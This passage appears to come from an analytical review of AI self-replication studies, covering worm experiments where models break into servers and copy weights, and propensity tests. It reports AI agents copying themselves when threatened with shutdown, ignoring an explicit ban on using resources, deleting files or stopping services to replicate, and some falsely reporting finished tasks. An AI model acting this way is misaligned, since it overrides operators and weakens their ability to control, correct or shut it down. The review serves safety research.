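The companies' own documents don't fill the gap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists evaluations on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and "high-stakes misalignment risks". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the models on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview does include "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" among six pathways to harm. Replication overlaps with several of these categories,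 but a rating in one of them isn't comparable with AISI's 60%, so it is hard to say where the trend stands now.

### The Fudan experiments

RepliBench tests the skills needed for self-replication separately, but researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had models attempt the whole task, and got much more alarming results from much weaker models. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. They told each agent to replicate itself as a running copy on the local device, then did not intervene. Llama succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Qwen in 9 of 10.

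Ten trials are too few to estimate these rates precisely. Five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%, and if the two models were equally good, a gap this large would still occur about one time in seven. The trials do show that both models could do the task fairly often.

In three failed trials, the Llama agent never worked out how to replicate, and in some of these it started a dummy program and treated it as the copy's model. In another failed trial, an agent suspected a conflict between programs and shut down the one running its own model, which ended the attempt. Neither model refused the instruction in any trial, which Pan and colleagues think may mean that the models had no safety training on the subject.

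Each agent had a command line on a machine that already held its weights and harness, with enough GPUs to run the original and the copy side by side. The team had first got a copy running on a second computer over a local network, but for safety it ran the repeated trials on one isolated machine. Switching off that machine would have stopped both the original and the copy.

In March 2025 Pan and colleagues extended the test to 32 open-weight models, again with ten trials each. This time they asked for a copy in a separate container, a sealed-off software environment that behaves much like another computer. The agent had to log in to a service that creates containers, using login details the researchers supplied. The researchers also left some necessary software off the installation list, so the agent had to notice what was missing. A trial succeeded if the copy answered a greeting. The new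 container was on the same physical server as the old one, so this test, too, is little evidence of whether an agent could escape an off switch.

Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. Like pass@10, this is a generous way of counting, because a model with a true success rate of 6.7% would have an even chance of being counted. But the two models that the paper singles out, with 32 billion and 123 billion parameters, succeeded in 70% of trials. A 14-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in 30%, although the paper's introduction gives only 10% for a model of that size.

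More capable models also succeeded more often. The correlation between a model's success rate and its score on LiveBench, a broad test of language models, was 0.69, and no model scoring below 39 succeeded. This suggests that copying oneself onto an open machine is more like ordinary system administration, which developers are trying to improve, than a special skill they could easily leave out.

### Is this more than copying files?

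The obvious criticism is that an agent that copies files on a machine it already controls is far from escaping. The agent didn't have to find, break into or pay for the machine, and no one was trying to stop it. METR's definition of autonomous replication includes earning money and using it to buy computing power, so the Fudan agents met only part of that definition.

Pan and colleagues claimed to follow the same approach as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had reported low risk for their own models. They suggest that the companies failed to draw out what those models could do. Their comparison also shows that the company tests included obtaining a machine on Google's cloud or setting up a Bitcoin wallet, whereas the Fudan agents used a login service on the local network. However, the companies hadn't asked their models to copy themselves.

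Pan and colleagues reply that the task is more than copy-and-paste, because no one told the agents how to get the copy running. In the successful trials, the agents' plans grew to about 30 parts on average as they discovered what the job involved. One agent guessed wrong several times about how to start its model on the new machine, then searched the files until it found the right way. A more capable Llama model resolved about 90% of the obstacles it met.

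Pan and colleagues also made replication harder by removing basic software from the target machine, occupying the network ports that the copy needed or leaving too little disk space. They describe runs in which the agent still replicated, sometimes by shutting down other services or deleting files on the target, but they give no success rates.

They also report a case of replication "without explicit instructions". The agent had been instructed to keep the system in operation during an upgrade. It read that the upgrade would shut it down permanently, and copied itself to a new server. The agent chose the method, but a person had supplied the goal of staying in operation, so this is weak evidence about what a model would do unprompted.

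The reply is a good answer to the charge of triviality, but it doesn't answer the charge that the agents were far from escape. That is because every obstacle in these experiments was a technical problem, such as a missing software package, and the agents never faced an opponent who adapted to what they did.

Still, the criticism is much weaker against a worm that a person launches. Such a worm controls a machine after each successful break-in, and if the machine has a suitable GPU, the worm's situation is then quite similar to the Fudan test. So the Fudan results are decent evidence that by the end of 2024, getting a copy to run was no longer the main difficulty, even for fairly small open-weight models. The difficulty was getting control of the machine, which neither Fudan study tested. Air and colleagues later tested hacking and copying together.

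### SOCK

Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) use the word "self-replication" loosely in *SOCK*, a smaller benchmark. They gave eight models five tasks, which ranged from duplicating the agent's code in the same folder to copying it into a neighbouring container. Two of the other tasks tested persistence, such as scheduling a program to restart itself. The models passed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task.

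Most of the models were closed, such as GPT-5 and Claude, so the agents didn't have their weights. The containers also had only about one gigabyte of disk space, far too little for the weights of such a model. The agents therefore copied only code. None of these 26 passes is a replication by the stricter standard that a copy must run without the original's servers.

The overall score is also hard to interpret. It combines success with speed, stealth and thrift, and one very low task score drags down the total. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks but came last with 7.58 out of 100, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and tied for first with 52.76. Raizada and colleagues present the score as a measure of efficiency, which is reasonable, but the tasks passed are a better guide to which model is most able to replicate.

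### How much weight the tests can bear

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded the quality of 19 studies, including RepliBench and the second Fudan paper. Three of them independently judged whether each study measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole of the ability, and whether the result would carry over to the real world. Both replication studies got a grade of reasonable on the first question and "proceed with caution" on the other two. Because one found evidence for autonomous replication and the other found evidence against it, the review's rules for combining studies led to an overall verdict of "speculative".

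That label makes the evidence look more contradictory than it is. The models in RepliBench had trouble building robust deployments from scratch and getting past realistic defences. The Fudan agents started with a project folder that already contained the scripts for running the model, and they met no defences. These results are compatible, and Uuk and colleagues themselves call the studies complementary. Their search for studies also ended in August 2025, so their verdict doesn't cover newer work.

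None of the 19 studies got the top grade for carrying over to the real world, and Uuk and colleagues think that grade may be impossible to reach for the most dangerous abilities under responsible research practices. A fully realistic test of replication would release an agent onto the internet to see whether anyone could get rid of it. Since nobody should do that, some doubt about the last stage will remain however many tests researchers run, so the lack of a demonstration is only limited reassurance.

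Models can also sometimes tell when they are in a simulation. AISI has confirmed that models can deliberately underperform on tests when told to, sometimes subtly enough to be hard to detect, but by the end of 2025 it had not caught any doing so unprompted. If a future model did, a low replication score would no longer be evidence that it can't replicate. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, by contrast, inflates scores.

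More realistic simulations would help with some of this. AISI is working on one that imitates an AI company's security, which would at least make the task of getting weights out harder to pass by luck. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) argues that even good capability tests are not enough to assess the risk. That seems right for a rogue model, but for a worm that a person launches, the most useful additional test is one in which the agent has to break into the machine before copying itself there.

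## Experiments in which models spread across networks and devices

Three teams published such experiments in 2026. Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade Research, had agents break into a server and copy a model onto it. Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, released an AI-driven worm on a simulated company network. Zhou and Freeman studied whether models could spread across cheap household gadgets. All three teams told their models to spread, so the results are evidence only about capability.

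### Breaking in and copying in a single run

Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments. In each one, an agent started on one machine and had to take over a second, which ran a small web application with one deliberate flaw. It then had to copy a model's weights and harness to the second machine and start the model there. The agent got instructions at the start and no help afterwards. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

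Four of the models were versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, and they copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models can't do that, because their makers keep the weights on company servers. Air and colleagues therefore put the weights of the largest Qwen model on the first machine and had the Claude and GPT models copy those instead. The table shows the results against the first of several targets.

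| Model | Weights it copied | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
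| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

The headline percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. This matters a lot for GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time. Leaving refusals out is reasonable for a worm that a person launches with an open-weight model, because further training can remove the model's tendency to refuse. Even without retraining, Qwen's refusals were inconsistent and depended on how Air and colleagues described the task. An attacker can't retrain a closed model, so the last column is probably fairer for Claude and GPT.

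The Claude and GPT results also aren't self-replication in the strict sense, because the copy on the new machine is a Qwen agent. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, but any further copying would be done by Qwen, which succeeds much less often. Air and colleagues included the closed models to estimate how well open-weight models will do once they catch up. The 81% figure is reasonable to use for that purpose, but it isn't evidence that Claude could copy itself.

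All three Claude models took full control of the target in at least 97% of the runs they didn't refuse, so the newer ones had almost no room to improve at breaking in, but they did improve at copying. Opus 4 got the weights onto the new machine in only 22% of runs. Opus 4.5 did so in 86%, but most of the copies it started never answered a request. Opus 4.6 mostly solved that problem too.

This complicates the Fudan result, in which much weaker models often got a copy running, but with ready-made scripts and on the same physical server. The Palisade agents had to send very large files to another machine and install the supporting software there. So getting a copy to run was probably still the main difficulty for agents, unless they had ready-made scripts. Breaking in also looked easier than it usually is because the targets were weakly secured.

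Progress on the whole task came suddenly. GPT-5.1 failed in all 85 runs that it didn't refuse, so its true success rate is probably below 4%. GPT-5.4, released four months later, succeeded in a third of its runs. One would expect such a jump when a model has to complete a long chain of steps and its weakest step improves. The jump supports the premise that the capability may arrive without clear warning. Casanova-Mazet, one of the outside experts in Live Science's article, considers the trajectory the new part of the study.

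The evidence of progress is weaker for open-weight models. Between one Qwen version and the next, the 35-billion-parameter model went from 0 successes in 25 runs to 4 in 31, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the share of runs in which it took full control of the target rose from 36% to 81%, which is almost certainly a real improvement.

Air and colleagues also emphasise that the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which needs only one GPU, matched GPT-5.4's success rate of 33%. With so few runs, either model's true rate could be from about 20% to 50%. The set-ups also differed. Claude and GPT did the whole job in one session, while the Qwen models broke in and then handed over to a second agent, because one session would have exceeded the amount of text they can work with. In half of the runs where the largest Qwen model took control of the target, the second agent never started.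 Some of Qwen's failures were therefore caused by the harness, and a better one would probably raise its scores.

### From one copy to the next

A worm's copies must be able to make further copies. Air and colleagues first tested this by saving successful copies and starting new runs from them against targets with different flaws. The largest Qwen model had succeeded in 19% of its runs against the first target. Its copies succeeded in 9% of runs against the second, and the next generation in 6% against the third. These rates again exclude refusals. If each copy had only one try, three successes in a row would happen about one time in a thousand.

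A real worm could keep trying, though. An agent that succeeds 6% of the time and attacks a new target every hour would make about 1.4 copies a day, so its reproduction number would be about 10 if copies last a week. This assumes the agent finds a new, equally weak target with a suitable GPU every hour, which is far more doubtful than the 6% success rate.

Refusals were a bigger obstacle to the chain than failed attempts. In the third round, the model refused in 327 of 421 runs, so only 1.4% of all runs ended with a working copy. A worm built on an unmodified Qwen model might therefore stall because its copies refuse to continue. But refusals are not a reliable protection, since the model refused in none of the 114 runs in the second round.

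Air and colleagues also tested self-replication across four rented servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one instruction to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the first server. It broke into the second, copied itself there and passed the instruction on, and its copies did the same to the third and fourth. The instruction contained no attack code and no information about the later targets, each of which had a different flaw. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy could still have continued.

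A single chain proves that this can happen, but not how often. Its speed is also a poor guide to how fast models would spread elsewhere, because the researchers had removed what is probably the slowest part of the job. Every server had a suitable GPU, and the next target always appeared under the same name, so the agent never had to search for one. Doubling every 54 minutes would turn one copy into more than 100 million within a day, but that could not happen in practice because it assumes no failures and no shortage of targets.

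Air and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the targets, which had no firewall for the web application, no limit on repeated requests and no system for detecting intruders. The targets also stored the login details for the whole machine where someone who broke into the application could find them. This is rare in practice, and a real attacker would usually need several more steps to get from the application to the machine. But the team used general-purpose harnesses and didn't train any model for the task, so a determined attacker could probably do better than these models did against the same targets.

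In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead of sending them from the first machine, though nobody had suggested this. A defender who watches only for large transfers between a company's own machines could therefore miss a replication, but anyone who monitors traffic from outside could still see the download.

### A worm on a mixed network

Guan and colleagues tested a worm that had to find its own targets in a simulated company network. The network had 33 virtual machines, from old Windows servers to small internet-connected devices, and the worm started with no information about them. The researchers gave every machine at least one known weakness, such as unpatched software or a default password. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre GPU. The team ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each,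 without intervening.

On average, the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and started copies on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chains reached seven generations, and the average was about five. Guan and colleagues also write that the worm broke into 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. Dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 weaknesses found gives 73.8%. The 62% figure for copies is correctly based on all 33 machines.

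The counts look reliable. The worm could edit its own code, so the team checked each machine directly for a running copy instead of relying on the worm's logs. This precaution is useful because some models in RepliBench reported finishing tasks they had never started.

Individual attempts to break in succeeded 44% of the time. In two-thirds of the failures, the worm had found the weakness and chosen a suitable method but wrote faulty attack code. It made up for this by trying again, often from another machine and with a different approach. Because it broke into easy machines quickly and failed repeatedly on hard ones, the hard machines pull the overall rate down. If each machine counts equally, the success rate is a little over 50%.

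Failed attempts did the worm very little harm here because nobody was monitoring the network. On a monitored network, each one gives defenders another chance to notice and respond, so a worm that needs many tries could do much worse than 62%. The network was also flat, meaning every machine could reach every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. Many companies divide their networks so that one infected computer can reach only some of the others.

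Only five of the 33 machines were supposed to have GPUs, so most copies consisted of the harness alone. In the main runs, even those five used a shared pool of GPUs supplied by the researchers, who had only 30 GPUs for several simulated networks. No copy in those runs therefore ran its own model. The researchers tested running the model separately on machines with real GPUs, and 22 of 32 attempts (69%) succeeded.

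The worm could plausibly have done both at once, but this is an inference from two experiments. Guan and colleagues accept that the worm may have spread faster in the main runs than one starting with a single GPU would. In their scenario, the worm had already taken over some GPU machines outside the company before the experiment began.

Much of the worm's ability came from its harness, which divided each attack into phases, stored what the agent had learned, supplied guidance on known weaknesses and included ready-made tools for installing copies. The model kept making errors during installation without those tools, but when it had them, 88% of successful break-ins led to a running copy.

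Guan and colleagues conclude that earlier tests underrated small models because their harnesses were too simple. If they are right, a company that bases an inability argument on tests with a basic harness may badly underestimate what an attacker could do with the model. But skilled people designed the harness that Guan and colleagues used. An attacker might manage the same, whereas a rogue model would have to build or find one.

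The most worrying result for defenders is that the worm could exploit flaws published after its model was trained. The team added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026. Using public information about these flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). If an AI worm needs only a published description, companies may have days to install a patch, instead of the two months they had before WannaCry. The worm still relied on flaws that other people had discovered, so prompt patching would have protected these machines.

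### Cheap household devices

Both experiments relied on data-centre GPUs, which are fairly scarce and whose owners usually pay attention to them. Zhou and Freeman wanted to know whether a model could manage without such hardware. They bought 15 Android TV boxes, each with 4 gigabytes of memory, for about $55 apiece. Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 was too large for one box, so they split it across all 15.

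The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). *Claude团队又搞事*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, points out that the researchers set up the boxes by hand. The test is therefore evidence that such hardware can run the model, but not that a model could spread to it and set itself up there.

At 0.39 tokens a second, the TV boxes produce about 34,000 tokens a day. The worm built by Guan and colleagues needed hundreds of model calls for each target. If an attack took, for illustration, 300 calls of 500 tokens each, the boxes would need about four and a half days per target. This fits Zhou and Freeman's expectation that the number of copies would take days to double.

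Such a group would also be fragile. Each box holds a different part of the model, so the model stops if one box loses power, unless another box holds the same part. If each box is on 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are on at the same time 46% of the time. The boxes in the test shared a local network. Infected boxes in 15 different homes would have slower connections, so the model would probably run even more slowly.

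量子位 describes the researchers' estimate of how much computing power a large outbreak could collect. The estimate starts from Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, mostly TV boxes or cheap routers. In groups of 15, the devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model. At the measured speed, these copies would together produce about 52,000 tokens a second. 量子位 instead gives 80,000, which it equates with 40 high-end data-centre GPUs.

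Either figure is tiny for two million devices. Someone who wanted computing power would do better to hijack a few dozen GPUs. The advantage of TV boxes for a worm is that few people would ever check whether theirs was infected. A population of this kind might therefore be very hard to remove but unable to do much, at least with hardware and models like these.

In a second experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model had to install and run a different model of similar size on nine types of hardware, including a hobbyist's circuit board, a Mac and a gaming PC. It succeeded on eight. A conventional worm usually runs only on the kinds of system its author planned for, so a worm that can work out how to use an unfamiliar device would have many more potential hosts.

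Zhou and Freeman also let copies leave notes for later ones. According to Nolan, 45% of first-generation attempts to set up a model succeeded, compared with 84% in the best later generation. Comparing against the best generation probably overstates the typical gain, but later copies did do better with the same weights. This is a modest exception to the rule that a worm with fixed weights doesn't become more capable as it spreads. It is also a measured example of the kind of inherited change outside the weights that could make copies harder to remove over time.

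The third experiment, which came closest to a spreading worm, used a firewalled network of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. The worm had to find the other machines, copy a model to them and get it working. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. It was the only open-weight model in the test to complete every step.

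But nothing in this experiment replicated by the strict definition. GLM-5.2 spread a model with 8 billion parameters instead of copying itself. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it, so switching off that server would have stopped the spread. The small model probably couldn't have carried on alone, because the models of 30 billion parameters or fewer in Zhou and Freeman's tests completed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order.

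The targets also had an open connection that required no login. Zhou and Freeman therefore treat the result as an upper bound on what would happen with real devices. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes the researchers as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The researchers expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by about the end of 2026 if past progress continues.

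Saxton also tested a model on the kind of computer a worm might find in a home, a cheap circuit board with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, had three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. One evening's trial is only an anecdote, but it helps illustrate why Zhou and Freeman needed 15 boxes to run a more capable model.

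### What each team left out

All three teams made part of the task easier, and the parts they simplified were different.

| | Air and colleagues | Guan and colleagues | Zhou and Freeman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the order | The researchers, who also named the target | The researchers, who left the worm to choose targets | The researchers, who told the worm to spread |
| How weak the targets were | One simple flaw each, no defences | At least one known weakness each, no active defences | No login required |
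| Whose weights the agent copied | Qwen models copied their own; Claude and GPT copied Qwen's | None in the main runs; the worm's own model in a separate test | Those of a small model, not GLM-5.2's |
| What remained undone | Finding suitable machines, getting past defences, surviving removal | Running every stage on captured GPUs in one experiment, finding rare weak machines, avoiding detection | Breaking in, and running the directing model on the devices themselves |

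In principle, little is missing for a person to launch an AI worm against poorly protected machines with GPUs. Guan and colleagues showed that a worm can find and break into varied machines, and Air and colleagues showed that a model can transfer its own weights from one server to the next. Combining the two would take real work and might fail in unexpected ways, but it would be surprising if it proved impossible, particularly with newer models than the ones they used.

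Whether such a worm could spread widely is much less certain, because none of these experiments measured how long it takes to find machines that are both vulnerable and powerful enough. A worm that could run on household devices would have far more targets, but as of October 2026 the models that fit on them couldn't do the whole task well enough.

The experiments provide even less support for fears about a rogue closed model. The Claude agents were excellent at installing another model's weights from a machine where the researchers had left them, but they didn't have to get Claude's own weights out of Anthropic's systems or find hardware that could run them.

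### How good the criticisms are

Most of the public criticism concerned Anthropic's study. The software executive Gregory Kurtzer objected that the programs spread on instruction, that the researchers' own test software launched them, and that the targets needed no password. In a post that Nolan quotes, he called the experiment "engineered to succeed, and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline". The Dispute Index lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology news site The Register. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick was more sympathetic and took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

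Kurtzer is right about the title, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, if people read it as a description of what happened. Someone who saw only the title could easily read it that way, but the model that directed the spread ran on a separate server and copied a different model. Zhou and Freeman disclosed both facts and claimed that small models may be months away from replicating.

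The complaint about passwords is weaker. Researchers who want to know whether a model can set up a copy on an unfamiliar device have good reason to make access easy, because a model that failed to break in would never get to attempt the setup. But easy access also makes a success harder to interpret. GLM-5.2's four successes in five trials measure how well it can find devices and install a model on them, not the chance that a worm would take over a real TV box.

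The smaller models couldn't complete the task even though nothing was locked, which is good evidence that they couldn't replicate on real devices either. This result supports the critics and is probably the strongest in the study.

The Dispute Index summarises Kurtzer's broader criticism as being that the experiments involved no self-replication, hacking or agency. This is mostly fair as a criticism of Anthropic's tests. It would be wrong about AI worm research in general, because the Qwen models in Air and colleagues' tests broke into other machines and copied their own weights there. None of the three studies involved agency, but that matters only for fears of a rogue model.

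A different criticism is that the danger comes mainly from poor security and is therefore not new. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. This criticism has considerable merit. Each target in the three experiments had a weakness that ordinary precautions would remove, such as installing patches, changing default passwords or requiring a login. Some of the flaws that Guan and colleagues planted were well known, including the one WannaCry used in 2017. If a device has no login, a conventional worm can take it over in seconds without AI.

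AI should make the biggest difference on a network where every machine has a different weakness. The fair comparison on such a network is with a conventional worm that carries many known attacks. Guan and colleagues agree that existing tools can try many attacks automatically, but argue that a robust worm would also have to choose among the attacks, recover from failures and use stolen passwords, which would take a lot of engineering.

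The results partly support this. The researchers compared the worm's performance on documented software flaws, for which published attack code often exists, and on general weaknesses such as bad settings, for which it had to work out an attack itself. The worm correctly identified the documented flaws 80% of the time and the general weaknesses 83% of the time. It then exploited 52% and 55%, respectively. A worm with a fixed list of attacks would probably do much worse on the general weaknesses, because their details differ from one machine to the next.

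Relying on ordinary security also means relying on people to practise it. Kimwolf infected two million devices, and a million computers still had Conficker after six years, which suggests that a great many people won't. But the owners of data-centre GPUs are generally more careful, and for now a capable worm needs their machines. Researchers could measure how much these owners' precautions would slow a worm by repeating the seven-day runs with half the machines patched, the network divided and ordinary commercial monitoring switched on.

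## Whether a model would copy itself without being told to

The threat from rogue models depends on propensity, and people were arguing about that long before there was anything to test.

### Why almost any goal might be enough

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot whose only purpose is to play chess. He argued that without special precautions it would resist being switched off, and would try to break into other machines and copy itself. If the robot chooses its actions by how much they help it win, it has a reason to stay on even if nobody gave it a wish to live, because it can't win games while it is off. Copies would also help it win, by providing more computing power and some insurance against shutdown. The same reasoning applies to a system that proves theorems or sells shoes. Staying on is an instrumental goal, meaning one that is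 useful for almost any other goal.

A simple inequality shows when the argument works. Suppose a system expects to reach its goal with probability p if it stays on. If people switch it off, the goal may still come about with probability q, because someone else may finish the job. Let V be the value the system places on the goal, and D the value it places on not defying people. It then resists shutdown only if

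(p − q) × V > D

For the chess robot, q and D are both zero, so it always resists shutdown. But if an equally good agent would take over the job, p and q are nearly equal and the system gains little by resisting. And if the system's goal is to do what its operators want, accepting a shutdown is one way to achieve it.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, rejects the conclusion. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to survive. Animals have that drive because they evolved it, they wrote, but AI systems would have it only if someone built it in. In an online debate that year, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a robot whose only goal was to fetch coffee would disable anyone who might switch it off. LeCun replied that designers would have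 to be very foolish to give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Omohundro expected these drives only where designers do nothing to counteract them, and LeCun expects designers to counteract them. In terms of the inequality, LeCun thinks people will make D large. The two sides disagree mainly about how reliably people can do that. This question has become harder since 2019 because a language model's goals come from training, not from anything developers write down, and nobody can simply read them off the weights.

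If Omohundro is right, systems with many different tasks should copy themselves unprompted whenever copying would help, and more often when threatened with shutdown. If LeCun is right, they should do so only when the task calls for it or training has taught them to, so the behaviour should vary a lot between developers, and a plain prohibition should usually stop it. Language models also learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to die. A model might imitate those stories without working out whether copying would help, and its behaviour would then depend heavily on how closely its situation resembled one of them.

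### Agents with an overloaded server

In 2024, researchers found that models in artificial test scenarios sometimes tried to copy their weights after learning that someone planned to replace or retrain them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory then looked for the same behaviour in more ordinary work. Its September 2025 paper, *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, covers 18 models, three of which were tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning, making 21 variants. Each variant had ten trials in each of two situations.

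In the load test, the agent ran as one instance of an online service on a cluster, a group of machines managed together. Its instructions were to keep response times and the request queue within healthy limits, and did not mention copying. As requests piled up, the agent could start more instances of itself, and 18 of the 21 variants did so at least once.

A human administrator would normally add instances to an overloaded service too, so the researchers used a stricter measure, the share of trials in which an agent made more copies than the task required. Their main claim, that over 50% of agents showed a pronounced tendency toward "uncontrolled self-replication", refers to these extra copies. In the load test, 14 of the 21 variants made too many copies at least once in ten trials, but only 7 did so in at least half of the trials.

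The table gives results for six of the variants. The termination test, described below, threatened to shut the service down.

| Model | Load test: trials with a copy | Load test: trials with too many | Termination test: trials with a copy | Termination test: trials with too many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
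| o4-mini | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Even the stricter measure provides little evidence of a drive to survive. The instructions didn't specify how many instances would be enough, so an agent that went straight to five may have been cautious. In one of the paper's examples of excess, a small Qwen model mistakenly multiplied an unrelated service that the researchers had added as a distraction, so the agent gained no extra copies of itself.

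The record of another run suggests that much of the excess copying came from acting too quickly. When a second instance failed to bring the load down, a Qwen model that reasoned step by step checked whether the new instance was working before it added more. Without this reasoning, the same model tended to raise the number of instances immediately. It made too many copies in 7 of 10 trials without reasoning and 5 of 10 with it, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

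The test also does not separate propensity from capability. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the 7-billion-parameter version never copied itself, the 32-billion version did so in 4 of 10 trials, and the 72-billion version did so in all 10. This trend is consistent with Omohundro's argument, but the smallest model may have had the same propensity to fix the overload and lacked the ability.

### A ban and a threat

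The most informative part of the study is a follow-up with four of the models, in which the researchers changed only the instructions. They first told the agents not to consume or interfere with any of the cluster's resources. They then kept the ban and added that any agent that failed would be shut down and replaced.

| Model | Trials with a copy, original task | With the ban | With the ban and the threat |
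|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion, without reasoning | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The researchers conclude that pressure to survive can bring the risk back, citing o4-mini, which copied itself in two of ten trials without the threat and three of ten with it. One extra trial is not evidence of an effect. Across all four models, the agents copied themselves in 21 of 40 trials without the threat and 22 of 40 with it. Two of the models copied themselves in nearly every trial even without the threat, which left little room for an increase, so the result is only weak evidence against the idea that these models would break rules to save themselves.

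The results for the ban are more worrying. LeCun's view suggests that a plain prohibition should work, and it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and mostly for o4-mini. Claude Sonnet 4 and the Qwen3 model kept replicating almost as before. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* says the Claude models stopped all replication under the ban, but its own results show Claude Sonnet 4 copying itself in all ten trials. The ban did make the task nearly impossible, so the agents had to disobey one instruction or the other, and these two models put the task ahead of the ban.

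### Copying to do a job and copying to survive

In the termination test, the agent's main task was to keep its service continuously available while an automated process kept reducing the number of instances to free up resources. The Claude models made too many copies in most trials, though they had never done so under load. The researchers took this as a sign that a threat to a model's core objective can bring out aggressive strategies that otherwise stay hidden.

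The agent may have been following its instructions, an explanation that fits at least as well. It was told to take whatever measures were appropriate to keep the service running, and it was the service, so copying itself was what the job required. The researchers counted a trial as fully successful only if the agent set up a separate group of instances that the automated process would not shrink. Only 7 of the 21 variants ever did this. Most of the others kept adding instances to the group that was being cut, which could not have saved them for long and looks more like clumsy administration than a plan to escape.

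The result still deserves some weight, though. In Omohundro's argument, a system that copies itself always does so because survival helps it achieve some other goal, which can be one that a person assigned. Knowing that the copying served a task therefore doesn't settle whether it is dangerous. It matters more whether the operators would have approved, and whether the agent would stop or remove the copies once they objected. The agents in the termination test showed a mild version of the problem, because they were working against a process that their operators' system was running. The study doesn't measure whether agents removed their extra copies after the load fell, which would have been a simple way to find out more.

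A cleaner experiment would give an agent a task that copying itself doesn't help with, an easy opportunity to copy itself, and a clear rule against doing so. In half of the trials, the agent would also learn that it was going to be shut down. Any difference between the two halves in how often the agent copied itself would then be hard to explain as an attempt to complete the task.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has also published these results in its general risk reports, so the three documents report only two experiments between them. The July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* covers the load test. It places most models in a green zone, suitable for routine use, and several others, mainly Qwen models, in a yellow zone that calls for stronger safeguards. The safety score used for these ratings mostly penalises excess copies. Claude Sonnet 4 copied itself in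 every trial but would still score about 0.95 out of 1, far above the 0.4 warning level.

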